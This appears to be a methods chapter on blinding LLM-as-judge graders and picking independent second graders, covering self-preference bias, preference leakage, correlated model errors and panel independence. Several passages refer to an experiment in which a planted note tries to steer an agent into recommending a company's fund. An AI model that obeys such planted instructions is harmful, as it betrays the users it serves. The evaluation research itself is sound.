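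## Hiding authorship and condition from the grader

Isolation hides the original conversation from the grader, but the work and its labels can still reveal which model wrote it and under which condition. Removing those clues is useful even when the grader and the author come from different model families, because they can bias the grader toward the condition that is expected to do better.

### How to blind a grader

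| What the grader could learn | Where the clue may be | How to hide it |
|---|---|---|
| The author | Model names in file names, headers or the reply | Random codes and neutral placeholders |
| The condition | The system prompt, folder names, remarks in the reply | Leave out the treatment that the experiment varies |
| The hypothesis | The study plan, project notes, the wording of the rubric | Describe the task neutrally |
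| The pairing | Two replies to the same task, side by side or in sequence | Grade each reply alone, in shuffled order |
| Earlier scores | A shared session or a spreadsheet column | Send the grader only the item and the rubric |

A short program can do most of this work:

1. Copy each saved reply under its random code. The codes must not follow a pattern, since a grader that sees A-01 to A-50 and B-01 to B-50 knows which replies belong together.
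2. Search the copies for model and company names, signatures, tool markers and headings that only one author uses. Delete them or replace them with the same placeholder everywhere.
3. Give every copy the same line breaks, bullets and heading style, unless the rubric scores formatting.
4. Shuffle the copies across authors and conditions.
5. Keep the originals and a list of every change, so that readers can check that the cleaning removed nothing the rubric scores.
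6. Match the codes to the authors only after saving every grade and deciding which replies to exclude.

Even after this cleaning, some replies in the Claude Code experiment would still have contained clues to their condition. If a model writes that the planted note may be part of a test, it probably received the warning about tests, but the reply may also score high because of that remark. Deleting the remark would make the grade inaccurate, so the blinding could only have been partial.

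### Blinding in the psychiatric-intake study

*Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake* (Schmidgall, Strother and colleagues, 2026) describes an unusually thorough blinding scheme. The study, led by Google DeepMind, compared a model before and after it trained by interviewing simulated patients. Thirty-two psychiatrists played patients in 60 scenarios, once with each version of the model, and 15 other psychiatrists graded the 120 transcripts.

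The graders knew only that the study compared two conversational AI systems, not how the systems differed, which one the researchers expected to do better, or that the transcripts came in pairs. No grader scored both transcripts of a pair. Each transcript had a random code, and each grader received their transcripts in a different random order. The researchers removed formatting markers, turn counts and information about response length, then gave all transcripts the same punctuation style, line breaks and headings. They also excluded psychiatrists who had published on AI in psychiatry in the previous two years, since they might have had stronger expectations.

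The psychiatrists who played the patients did not know which version they were talking to either. This matters because their expectations could have changed the conversation, as with Clever Hans. They spoke to the two versions at least 48 hours apart, in an order the researchers balanced across scenarios.

The graders did receive each scenario's answer key. They needed it to judge the diagnosis, and it was the same for both versions.

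Interview length was the one remaining clue to which version had produced a transcript. The trained version took a median of 60 turns per interview, compared with 8 for the original. Each grader scored eight transcripts on average, enough to notice that some were much longer than others. The trained version got the higher score in 46 of the 60 pairs, but a grader who guessed that the long interviews came from the improved system might have scored them generously.

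Schmidgall and colleagues checked whether the trained version gained more in pairs with a larger difference in length. The correlation was weak, at 0.18 (95% confidence interval −0.09 to 0.43). This is only partly reassuring, because a grader who recognised the long transcripts and added a point to each would produce no correlation. The bonus would be the same for 40 extra turns as for 80. Shortening the transcripts was impractical because the graders were partly judging how thorough the questioning was. Asking the graders afterwards which version had produced each transcript would have tested the blinding more directly.

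### Testing the blind

A guessing test is easy to run with model graders. The researcher takes an equal number of replies from each author and asks the grader's model, in new sessions, who wrote each one. These sessions must be separate from the grading so that the question doesn't draw the grader's attention to authorship. With two authors and 100 replies, random guessing gives between 40 and 60 correct answers about 95% of the time, so 65 correct answers would mean the blinding had failed. A second test should ask about the condition.

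Whether a model appears to recognize its own writing depends on how it is asked. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) found that GPT-4 rarely claimed a summary as its own when it saw one summary at a time, even if it had written it. If half the sample is the model's own writing, always answering "not mine" is right half the time, which looks like successful blinding. Showing the model two replies and asking which one it wrote avoids this problem. But a comparison provides more clues, so this test is stricter than a study needs if the grader will see only one reply at a time.

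A score far below chance is also a warning, because a model that picks the right author only 20% of the time can tell the replies apart but attributes them to the wrong authors. It may be attributing the better reply to itself. A model can also guess correctly from the quality of the replies, so the test is easier to interpret when they are similar in quality.

If the grader guesses the author or condition too well, the researcher can look for the clue, remove it and test again on new replies. If the clue is part of what the rubric scores, the researcher should leave it in and publish the guessing rate with the results.

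### How much a label changes the score

In most experiments, hiding a label doesn't remove the author's style. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by having models grade selections instead of writing. Ten models each chose the 20 sentences they considered most useful for a story from a pool of 200 ready-made ones. Each sentence described an event, a character, a setting or a style. Each model did this 30 times, which produced 300 selections containing no text written by the models.

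Each of the same ten models then graded all 300 selections three times without labels, for a total of 9,000 gradings. They scored each selection from 1 to 7 on originality, coherence, how much the elements depended on each other, and whether the story would be worth telling.

The selections still contained traces of their authors. A simple program that compared each selection with the five most similar ones identified the right model 50.7% of the time, against 10% by chance.

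Seven of the ten graders gave their own selections higher average scores than other models' selections. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, at 1.09 points, but most other graders also scored its selections highly. After adjusting for each grader's leniency and each author's quality, Chae and colleagues found an average self-preference of +0.181 points. It fell to +0.003 when they left out Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3, which barely distinguished between selections. Each put at least 81% of its ratings on two neighbouring scores in every category.

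Two graders with no clear preference for their own selections could still create an apparent bias. In the raw scores, Llama 4 Maverick favoured its own selections by only 0.04 points, and Mistral Large 3 scored its own 0.08 points lower than others'. The apparent bias probably arose because their selections were weak. If other graders give a model's selections a 4 and everyone else's a 5, then under the analysis, an unbiased model would also score its own selections about a point lower. A model that gives everything a 5.5 therefore appears to favour itself.

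The average of +0.003 does not rule out that some graders favoured their own selections, because opposite biases can cancel out. When Chae and colleagues kept all ten graders and let the bias differ between them, the average was still +0.181, but the 95% confidence interval widened to between −0.08 and 0.44. Individual biases varied with a standard deviation of 0.41 points. There is therefore good evidence that these models had no strong shared tendency to favour their own unlabelled selections, but weaker evidence that any particular model had no such tendency.

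In the second experiment, the researchers added labels. For each grader, they matched 40 of its own selections with 40 by other models that it had scored almost equally without labels. The grader then scored each selection three times as "your own selection" and three times as the work of "another language model", which made 4,800 gradings across all graders.

| Who made the selection | Labelled as the grader's own | Labelled as another model's |
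|---|---|---|
| The grader | 4.92 | 4.50 |
| Another model | 4.91 | 4.48 |

The label changed the average score by about 0.43 points, regardless of who had made the selection. All ten graders gave higher scores under the "own" label. Compared with its unlabelled scores, Claude Opus 4.7 raised selections labelled as its own and left the others about the same. GPT-5.5 lowered selections labelled as another model's and left those labelled as its own about the same. Six graders both raised the selections labelled as their own and lowered those labelled as another model's.

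The researchers had matched the selections on each grader's own unlabelled scores, which would have hidden any favouritism in those scores. The near-identical rows are therefore not separate evidence that the true author made no difference.

The effect also appeared in ordinary writing, but it was weaker. The ten models wrote 90 research proposals, and Claude Haiku 4.5 rewrote them in a common style. On a ten-point scale, the "own" label raised the overall score by 0.20 points and the novelty score by 0.24, but lowered the feasibility score by 0.12.

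### Comparing the label studies

Khullar and colleagues concluded that explicit authorship labels hardly affect ratings. They asked models to rate the security risk of unsafe code patches from 0 to 10, telling them that the patch was their own, that another model had written it, or nothing about its author. Each model's average ratings under these three conditions were typically within half a point of each other.

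The studies used different scales, so a fair comparison divides each shift by the distance between the lowest and highest possible scores.

| Study and task | Shift in points | Scale | Share of the scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chae and colleagues, story selections | 0.43 | 1 to 7 | 7% |
| Chae and colleagues, research proposals | 0.20 | 1 to 10 | 2% |
| Khullar and colleagues, unsafe code | Typically up to 0.5 | 0 to 10 | Up to 5% |

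The results barely conflict. The shift for research proposals is well within the range that Khullar and colleagues reported, and the shift for story selections is slightly outside it, at 0.7 points on a scale from 0 to 10. The story labels moved scores from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 by about 0.5 points each, which is closer to that range, but moved scores from Gemini 3.1 Pro by 1.1.

The remaining difference may come from the task. A database query that lets an attacker in is dangerous whoever wrote it, but the originality of a story idea is a matter of taste, so a label has more room to influence the score. The studies also had different aims. Khullar and colleagues tested whether labels could explain the large shifts they saw when a patch appeared in the model's own turn, and an effect of half a point was too small to do so. Chae and colleagues were looking for any effect of labels, and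 used thousands of gradings to measure a small one.

A half-point shift won't change the verdict on a patch that a grader rates 9 out of 10 for risk, but it can reverse the ranking of two models whose averages differ by 0.3. Removing a label takes almost no effort, so a researcher has little reason to leave it in.

How labels affect a grader can depend on the material. Panickssery and colleagues swapped the labels on pairs of news summaries, so that each grader's own summary carried another author's name. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 switched to the summary now labelled as theirs on one collection of articles, but the swap made no clear difference on the other.

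Some labels can also bias a grader against work by models. In *The Human-Authorship Halo*, Haverals and Martin (2026) asked 556 people and 13 models which of two passages better matched a literary style. One passage came from an English translation of Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style* and the other from GPT-4.

| Labels | People choosing GPT-4's passage | Models choosing GPT-4's passage |
|---|---|---|
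| None | 55.3% | 49.4% |
| Correct | 47.8% | 29.8% |
| Reversed | 61.5% | 64.1% |

Reversing the authorship labels moved the models' choices by 34.3 percentage points and people's by 13.7. The models showed a similar bias when the labels said only "AI-authored" and "Human-authored", so Queneau's fame doesn't explain it. A study that compares a model with human experts should therefore hide from the grader which answers came from people, even if the grader has no connection to the model.

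### Why hiding names may not be enough

Researchers have proposed two explanations for why a grader favours its own work even when the work is unlabelled. One is *self-recognition*, in which the grader detects that it wrote the text and favours it for that reason. The other is familiarity, in which the grader favours any text that resembles what it would write, whoever wrote it.

Panickssery and colleagues provided early evidence for self-recognition, using news summaries written by GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Llama 2 and people. GPT-4 picked out its own unlabelled summaries with 73.5% accuracy. Training GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 on 500 articles to recognise their own summaries raised their accuracy above 90%. The better a model became at recognising its own summaries, the more it preferred them.

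This pattern fits the explanation but does not prove it, as Panickssery and colleagues acknowledge. Training a model to recognise its own summaries could also change which summaries it rates highly. The study had no human ratings of the summaries, so it could not show how much of the preference was justified.

The familiarity explanation relies on the text's perplexity for the grader. A language model reads a text one token at a time and gives each token a probability based on what came before. For a text of *n* tokens with probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ:

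perplexity = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*)

If a model gives three tokens the probabilities 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, their product is 1/64 and the perplexity is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. A model's own text usually has a low perplexity for that model.

Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested this explanation on conversations for which people had chosen the better of two answers. Four of the six graders whose perplexity they could calculate favoured low-perplexity answers more strongly than people did. When these four compared answers with similar differences in perplexity, they chose their own about as often as they chose other models'. This suggests that familiarity mattered more than authorship.

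GPT-4 was the grader with the largest bias, but Wataoka and colleagues could not calculate its perplexity. It chose its own answer in 94% of cases where people also preferred it, but chose the other answer in only 42% of cases where people preferred that one. *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators* (2024) used GPT-3's perplexity as a substitute and found that GPT-4 favoured low-perplexity summaries more than expert raters did. GPT-4 also tended to give lower scores when the source article had a high perplexity, although it was not grading the article.

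Later results suggest that perplexity explains only part of a grader's preferences. In *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026), a grader compared answers in different languages, and its preference correlated with the difference in perplexity at only about −0.3 to −0.4, so perplexity accounted for roughly 9% to 16% of the variation. Chae and colleagues also argue against familiarity as an explanation, because their graders showed no shared preference for their own selections when these were unlabelled. But their experiment is a weak test of perplexity, because all the selections used sentences from the same pool, in shuffled order.

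If a grader favours its own work because it recognises it, hiding the clues to authorship should help. If it favours the work because the text is familiar, the bias doesn't depend on identifying the author, and it will also extend to other authors who write in a similar way. A grader that can't guess who wrote the work when tested can therefore still be biased by style.

Grading one reply at a time may make it harder for a model to recognise its own. Panickssery and colleagues found that models were worse at recognising their own summaries when they had nothing to compare them with. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* suggests this as a possible reason self-preference was stronger when graders chose between two answers.

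### Disguising the author's style

If an answer's style reveals its author, researchers can try to hide authorship by changing the style. Mahbub and Feng tested this in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (2026), using multiple-choice questions about long passages. Each model chose an option and gave a short reason. A grader then compared its own answer with another model's when exactly one of the two was correct.

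An uninvolved model, Llama 3.3 70B, first replaced two words in the grader's own answer with synonyms. This made graders less likely to choose their own wrong answers. The table shows results for four of the nine graders.

| Grader | Chose the correct answer when its own was wrong | Recognised its own answer |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 26.8% → 33.5% | 8.3% → 7.1% |
| Kimi K2 | 28.8% → 32.2% | 67.0% → 65.9% |
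| GPT-OSS 20B | 28.3% → 31.4% | 76.2% → 72.9% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 60.6% → 63.9% | 46.2% → 42.8% |

The improvement was modest. After the change, three of these graders still chose their own wrong answer about two thirds of the time. For Mistral Small and Kimi K2, accuracy rose by much more than recognition fell, so reduced self-recognition may not fully explain the improvement.

Another possible explanation is that the new words made the answers worse. To check this, Mahbub and Feng had 30 people compare 500 original answers with the altered versions, without knowing which was which, and found no difference in quality. The five main graders' judgements also changed much more when synonyms were added to their own answers than when they were added to other models' answers. Both results suggest that the synonyms worked mainly by making the answers less recognisable or less familiar to the grader.

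The synonyms can also discourage a grader from choosing its own answer when that answer is correct. Across all questions with one correct answer, accuracy rose for six of the nine graders and fell for three, with the largest fall for DeepSeek-V3. Mahbub and Feng changed only the grader's own answers and did not test changing both. A real study would have to treat every author's work the same way.

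They then tried to remove the difference in style completely. Each grader paraphrased the other model's answer, so both answers sounded like the grader. This made the bias worse. The graders identified their own answers more accurately and chose their own wrong answers more often.

Mahbub and Feng attribute this to graders relying on both style and opinion. With the difference in style gone, the two answers differed mainly in which option they chose, and the grader favoured the option it had chosen itself. Rewriting can't hide that difference without changing the answer. It is also possible that paraphrasing made the correct answers less convincing, since the human quality check covered only the synonyms.

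A further experiment showed that style still had an independent influence. The researchers attached a reason written by the grader to the other model's correct option, and a reason written by the other model to the wrong option the grader had originally chosen. The three stronger graders became more likely to choose the correct option when its explanation was in their own style.

### When rewriting changes what is graded

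Rewriting is safest when a program can check that nothing important has changed. In another test, Mahbub and Feng had an uninvolved model restyle Python programs that the graders had written. They ran both versions of each program and discarded the 2% whose output differed. Two graders then compared the restyled programs with correct ones by six other models. The graders' accuracy rose in eight of the twelve comparisons and stayed the same in the other four.

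Ordinary prose has no such check. Suppose a reply in the Claude Code experiment says, "I notice a pull toward recommending our own fund, and I can't confirm that the note is genuine." A rewriting model might shorten this to "The note may not be genuine." This hides Claude's recognisable style, but it also removes the statement that the note favours the company's fund. A reply that deserved a 3 for identifying the planted instruction might now get a 2. If GPT-4o's plainer replies lose less in the rewriting, the rewriting also changes how the two models compare.

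Rewriting can also improve a reply, for example by making a confusing explanation clear. It is therefore unsuitable when the rubric scores clarity, tone or whether the author followed formatting instructions.

If rewriting is necessary, one model that is neither an author nor a grader should rewrite every reply with the same prompt. A person can then grade the original and rewritten versions of perhaps 50 replies, in random order. The average change in score should be about the same for every author and condition. If Claude's scores fall by 0.3 and GPT-4o's stay the same, the researcher should grade the originals and accept that the blinding is incomplete.

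### Steering the bias away inside the model

Another approach changes the grader instead of the text. *Breaking the Mirror* (Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tried this with Llama 3.1 8B, which compared its own news summaries with GPT-3.5's. The reference was the majority vote of three uninvolved models.

The researchers used *activation steering*, which adds a fixed pattern of numbers to a model's internal activity while it works. One way to find the pattern is to record the activity during biased and unbiased verdicts and subtract one average from the other. Another is to adjust the pattern step by step until it makes the unbiased verdict more likely. They compared both methods with training the model further on examples of good and bad verdicts. The table shows how many verdicts each method reversed, with the authors' names hidden during steering.

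| Method | Undeserved votes for its own summary | Deserved votes for its own summary | Deserved votes for the other summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering, from averages | 97% | 87% | 23% |
| Steering, adjusted step by step | 97% | 47% | 50% |
| Further training | 49% | 11% | 8% |

Only the reversals in the first column are corrections, and the others turn right verdicts into wrong ones. The pattern from averages seems mostly to have made the grader more likely to choose the other model's summary, whether or not it was better.

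Suppose a grader gives 100 verdicts, of which 20 are undeserved votes for itself, 40 are deserved votes for itself and 40 are deserved votes for the other model, so it is right 80% of the time. Steering with the step-by-step pattern would correct about 19 wrong verdicts but make about 39 correct ones wrong, lowering its accuracy to 61%. Further training would correct about 10 and make about 8 wrong, raising its accuracy to 82%.

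Barzdukas and colleagues also tried a prompt that reminded the grader about self-preference, but it corrected none of the undeserved votes, so researchers can't rely on telling a grader to be fair. Steering is not yet a practical alternative. It changes too many correct verdicts and requires access to the model's internal activity, which companies do not normally provide for closed models.

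## Choosing an independent second grader

Isolation and blinding control what a grader sees, but they don't change its preferences or correct its mistakes. To find those, a researcher needs a second grader that is unlikely to share them. The table lists the options from least to most independent.

| Second grader | What it can reveal | What it can miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same model in a new context | Unstable verdicts | Errors and preferences that the model repeats | One more grading run |
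| A sibling model | Errors peculiar to one version | Favouritism towards the family, and errors from shared training | One more run |
| Another developer's model | The first grader's favouritism towards its own family | Errors common to most models | One more run |
| A panel of models | Items on which models disagree | Errors that most members share | One run per member |
| People | Errors that models share | Errors from expectations, fatigue or lack of expertise | About six minutes a reply |

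### Repeatability is not independence

AlGhamdi (2026), in *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System*, used Claude Code to grade handwritten exams from a university computer graphics course. The exam was worth 20 marks, and the grader, Claude Opus 4.6, received a detailed marking scheme. It graded 60 papers in about 45 minutes, using some 27,000 tokens per student. A week later, a fresh session with the same settings regraded 15 of the papers.

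The two sets of totals had an *intraclass correlation coefficient* (ICC) of 0.96. The ICC measures how much of the variation in scores comes from real differences between the papers:

ICC = variance between papers ÷ (variance between papers + variance between runs + remaining variance)

Variance is the average squared distance from the mean. AlGhamdi's figures imply a variance of about 13.7 between papers, almost none between the averages of the two runs, and about 0.5 left over. Differences between papers therefore make up 13.7/14.2, or 0.96, of the total variance. On a common scale, anything above 0.90 is excellent.

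Both runs were still more generous than AlGhamdi's own grades for the same papers. The first averaged 1.18 marks above those grades, and the second averaged 0.18 marks above the first. The ICC doesn't measure this generosity, because adding the same number of marks to every score in both runs leaves it unchanged. It also depends on how much the papers vary. If the variance between papers had been lower, at 1, the same random error would have given an ICC of only 0.67.

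Repeating the run revealed unstable scoring on a question that asked for drawings, where only 5 of the 15 papers got the same score both times. A second run is therefore a good way to find unstable verdicts, which a researcher can discard or escalate, though a stable verdict may still be wrong.

### Sibling models

Different models from one developer often share training data and methods. In *Beyond the Document* (Rhodes and Kang, 2026), a company's test of its own document format, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5 graded 12,000 answers without being told which condition had produced them. The kappa between the two graders was 0.86 to 0.95. A third Claude model produced the answers in the company's main comparison, and Claude also helped write the questions and reference answers. Rhodes and Kang acknowledge that the graders' agreement is no substitute for independent human validation.

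Favouritism towards Claude would not necessarily have distorted the main comparison, because Claude Sonnet 5.5 wrote the answers in all four conditions being compared. It would matter more when comparing Claude with the study's other model, a small Qwen model.

Graders sometimes favour other models from their own family. When Spiliopoulou and colleagues adjusted for human ratings of quality, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet still gave these related models higher scores. A second grader from the same family can catch a mistake that only one version makes, but its agreement with the first grader is weak evidence that the family's models were graded fairly.

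### Graders that favour their students

A model can also be related to a grader from another company through its training data, because many developers train models on text that a stronger model wrote. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025; ICLR 2026) tested whether graders favour "students" trained on text the graders wrote.

GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered the same 30,000 prompts. The researchers trained separate copies of two smaller models, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5-14B, on each set of answers. The three large models then compared pairs of answers that these copies gave to open-ended questions.

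For each student, the researchers calculated how far its win rate with its own teacher exceeded its average with both graders:

leakage = (win rate from own teacher − average win rate from both graders) ÷ average win rate from both graders

The leakage score for a pair is the average for the two students. Suppose GPT-4o and Gemini grade the same comparisons between their students, and each prefers its own student in 62% of them. Each student then wins 62% with its teacher as grader and 38% with the other, so which student looks better depends only on the grader. Each student's average win rate across the two graders is 50%, and its teacher's figure is 12 points higher, so the leakage score is 12/50, or 24%.

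Li and colleagues graded Mistral 7B students with models from the GPT and Gemini families, and varied how the grader was related to the model that wrote the training data.

| Relationship | Average leakage score |
|---|---|
| The grader wrote the training data | 23.6% |
| A student of the grader wrote it, using the same prompts | 19.3% |
| A student of the grader wrote it, using different prompts | 22.3% |
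| A sibling from the same series wrote it (GPT-4o data, GPT-4 Turbo grader) | 8.9% |
| A sibling from another series wrote it (GPT-4o data, GPT-3.5 Turbo grader) | 2.8% |

The preference was almost as strong after an extra generation of training. It was much weaker between sibling models, but the low score for the older series could also be because GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro were weaker graders. A grader that chooses at random would have a leakage score near zero whatever its relationship to the student.

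The effect was also not universal. When GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 graded each other's students, the average leakage was −0.1% for Mistral and 1.7% for Qwen. The models are from 2024, so these effect sizes may not apply to current graders. The leakage score also has no human reference, and part of it could reflect real differences in preference between the two graders.

Asking graders to identify their students' work is an unreliable way to detect this bias, since they were right only 30% to 53% of the time. The answers did contain traces of their origin, because a small classifier trained for the job told the three teachers' students apart with 82% accuracy. Rewriting answers to remove their style roughly halved leakage between GPT-4o and Gemini, from 17.5% to 9.0%, but reduced it only from 18.8% to 14.6% between Llama and Gemini.

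Researchers should therefore check which models supplied the training data for the model being graded, as well as which company released that model. Leakage rose steadily with the share of synthetic data, and there was no safe threshold. Developers often don't disclose where their training data came from. When they don't, comparing two unrelated graders can at least show whether the ranking depends on the grader.

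### Different developers, the same mistakes

A grader from another developer avoids most of these family connections, but it may still make the same mistakes as the model that wrote the answers. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how much more often models choose the same answers than their accuracy would predict. They then had nine graders mark free-text answers from 39 models as right or wrong without an answer key.

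All nine graders gave higher marks to models that resembled them. The relationship weakened but remained after the researchers adjusted for accuracy, with correlations between 0.35 and 0.65. For example, Qwen2.5-72B passed 71% of answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B and 67% from Llama 3.1 70B, although Llama scored 51% on multiple-choice versions of the questions and Qwen2.5-7B scored 41%.

Goel and colleagues also compared each of 130 models with models of similar ability from other developers, and found that more capable models made more similar mistakes. Harder questions explained little of this trend. The study shows a correlation between similarity and favourable grades, but not that making a grader less similar would remove the bias.

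Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found the same pattern on a larger scale. On one leaderboard of 71 models, when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Random choice among the three wrong answers would give 33%. This baseline probably overstates how unusual the agreement is, since some wrong answers are more tempting than others, but whatever the cause, a second grader may repeat the first one's errors.

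On that leaderboard, sharing a developer was associated with only 2.2 percentage points more agreement between two models. Greater accuracy mattered more, at about 5.5 points for each standard deviation in either model's accuracy. On a second leaderboard of 349 models, sharing a developer mattered more, at 6.6 points compared with about 1.4 for accuracy.

Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the answer key for grading other models. Each grader overrated models weaker than itself, especially those related to it, and underrated stronger ones.

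| Author | Right answers | Right answers the grader rejects | Wrong answers the grader accepts | Score from the grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker model | 60 | 5 | 10 | 65 |
| Stronger model | 90 | 14 | 6 | 82 |

The real gap is 30 points, but the grader reports 17. It has no preference for either author.

### How much does another family help?

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two graders accept the same false claim:

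shared false acceptance = *p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ* × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)) × √(*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the rates at which each grader accepts false claims, and *ρ* is the correlation between their errors. If the errors are independent, *ρ* is 0 and only the first term remains.

A second grader's accuracy can matter more than whether it is related to the first. Suppose each grader accepts 20% of false claims and their errors have a correlation of 0.36. Both then accept the same false claim in 9.8% of cases, compared with 4% if their errors were independent. Replacing one with a grader from another family might reduce the correlation to 0.26, which lowers the rate to 8.2%. Halving both graders' error rates while the correlation stays at 0.36 lowers it to 4.2%.

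The two correlations in this example are the averages that Gorbett and colleagues measured within and across five model families. The actual rate of shared false acceptance was 9.8% within families and 8.9% across them. With a second method of reading the models' judgments, the rate was slightly higher across families (8.9%) than within them (8.4%). Individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so the choice of pair mattered far more than whether the two models came from the same family. These comparisons used open-weight models and read each judgment from the model's internal activity, so the results may differ for written verdicts.

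The study also describes a way to find some shared errors without an answer key. The researcher gives each grader a claim and, separately, its opposite, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is more than 72." If both graders accept both claims, they must have made the same error. The test misses cases where both graders accept the false claim and reject the true one, because these look like ordinary agreement.

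A second grader from another developer is still useful. It may make the same mistakes as the model that wrote the answers, but there is no direct reason for it to favor that model's writing.

### Why a unanimous panel can be wrong

Adding graders works well when their errors are independent. If five graders are each right 80% of the time, all five will be wrong on about 3 items in 10,000. If they share the same misconceptions and fail on the same items, all five will be wrong on 2,000. In the Claude Code experiment, five graders that took any official-looking note at face value would vote 5–0 to pass a reply that did the same.

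Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured where real panels fall between these extremes. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The reference was the majority answer of 100 people. Kohli estimated how many independent graders the panel was worth:

effective votes = *k* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1) × average correlation between errors)

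A panel of nine graders with an average correlation of 0.391 was equivalent to 2.18 independent graders. The panel was wrong on 9.1% of the items on which all nine agreed, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. Across all items, the panel was right on 72.0% and its best member on 71.8%. On two similar datasets, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points.

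Many of the sentences were ambiguous, so some of the graders' "errors" may be reasonable readings. But even on items where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel of nine graders had only 2.67 effective votes. On the full set, asking the graders to reason first reduced the number of effective votes to 1.94. The first five graders supplied about 90% of the panel's independence, so the other four added cost but little independence.

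*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a similar result for answering questions. Models that failed on a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of questions, but voting could not identify which one.

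These comparisons are a little unfair to panels, because a researcher needs an answer key to find the best member. Panels also help in some settings. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of labels for online shopping data, 21 grader configurations provided only about 2.6 effective votes, yet the panel outperformed every individual grader.

The studies differ on how much it helps to mix families.

| Study | Correlation of errors within families | Across families |
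|---|---|---|
| Gorbett and colleagues | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| Kohli | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| *SynthAVE* | 0.53 | 0.34 |

In Kohli's panel, the most closely correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60, although they come from different companies. A researcher therefore can't rely on company names to choose a diverse panel, and should calculate the correlations on a sample with known answers. If a panel is worthwhile, a few accurate graders from different families are a better choice than one model run with many prompts.

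### Hiding the first verdict

A second grader that sees the first verdict may copy it. Suppose two graders working separately would agree on 80 of 100 replies. If the second grader sees the first one's verdicts and adopts them on half of the other 20, agreement rises to 90, even though the second grader has contributed less independent evidence.

In *The Judge is Part of the Experiment*, Guerra, Qu and Hu (2026) tested how other opinions affect a grader. A model answered a question, read the views of six simulated people, and answered again. Six graders then rated the final answer from 1 to 5, once without seeing those views and once with them. The graders rated the same answer both times, so any consistent change in the ratings came from the grader.

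The added views changed ratings in opposite directions for different graders, so no standard correction could remove the effect. On questions about common misconceptions, Mistral 7B tended to give higher ratings when the six people were right and lower ratings when they were wrong. Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B, GPT-4o and GPT-5.4-mini showed the reverse, and Qwen2.5-7B hardly changed.

This evidence is indirect, because the graders saw other answers to the question, not another grader's score. Temkit's finding that earlier verdicts in a conversation shift later ones supports the same conclusion. Guerra and colleagues also cite research in which seeing an earlier rating influenced people's ratings.

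A simple way to hide one grader's verdicts from the other is to give both the same items from the original files and have a program save their scores separately. AlGhamdi finished grading by hand before Claude Code started, and compared the two sets of scores only when both were complete. A later discussion can correct mistakes, but the researcher should keep the original scores, since the revised ones are no longer independent.

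### People as graders

People are the best check on errors that models share, but they make mistakes too. After comparing grades for a separate sample of 20 exams, AlGhamdi revised 11 human grades and 7 of Claude's, and raised eight of the human grades to match Claude's. The human grades in that study came from one person, who taught the course, wrote the exam and ran the experiment, so another examiner might have found Claude less generous.

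People are not fully independent of each other either. Kohli estimates that ten people would provide 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes, about twice as many as the nine models provide, assuming the people are interchangeable. People also supplied the reference answers, which favours them in the comparison.

Human graders need the same blinding as models because labels can sway people too. The farm-animal trials showed this, as did Haverals and Martin's test of literary passages.

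Graders who tire during long sessions may miss details or become more or less strict. AlGhamdi graded 35 papers in two sittings within 48 hours to limit this drift. Spiliopoulou and colleagues inserted deliberately damaged answers as attention checks, removed annotators who repeatedly missed them, and had others redo their work. The annotators' average accuracy was 91% on a sample that more experienced annotators had also graded. Shuffling the replies also helps keep fatigue from affecting mostly one condition.

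A human grader must also be competent to judge the work. Someone who can't read code is independent of the model that wrote it, but will not catch bugs in the code.

### Matching the grader to the study

The choice depends on how much judgment the rubric requires and what would happen if the result were wrong.

| Rubric | Low stakes, such as a pilot | High stakes, such as a published claim or a release decision |
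|---|---|---|
| A program or answer key can settle most items | Use the program or key | Also have a person check a sample of its verdicts |
| Clear criteria that require reading | Re-rate a sample with another developer's model | Re-rate everything with another developer's model, and have a person grade a random sample |
| Quality, tone or other matters of judgment | Use models from two developers and report their results separately | Have at least two qualified people grade a sample separately, and treat model grades as supporting evidence |

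A grader from outside the author's model family still has to pass a test on items with known answers. Where an answer key exists, the grader should have it. In the study by Guerra and colleagues, four small graders rated correct answers an average of 1.6 points above wrong ones without the key and 3.3 points above with it.

In the Claude Code experiment, a GPT model would have been a poor second grader, because GPT-4o wrote half of the replies. A model from a third developer could have re-rated all 400. It is fairly clear whether a reply followed the planted note, so one person could have checked a random sample of those verdicts. The 1-to-5 score for report quality depends more on taste, so a published claim based on it would have needed two people.

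## Calculating agreement and correcting the result

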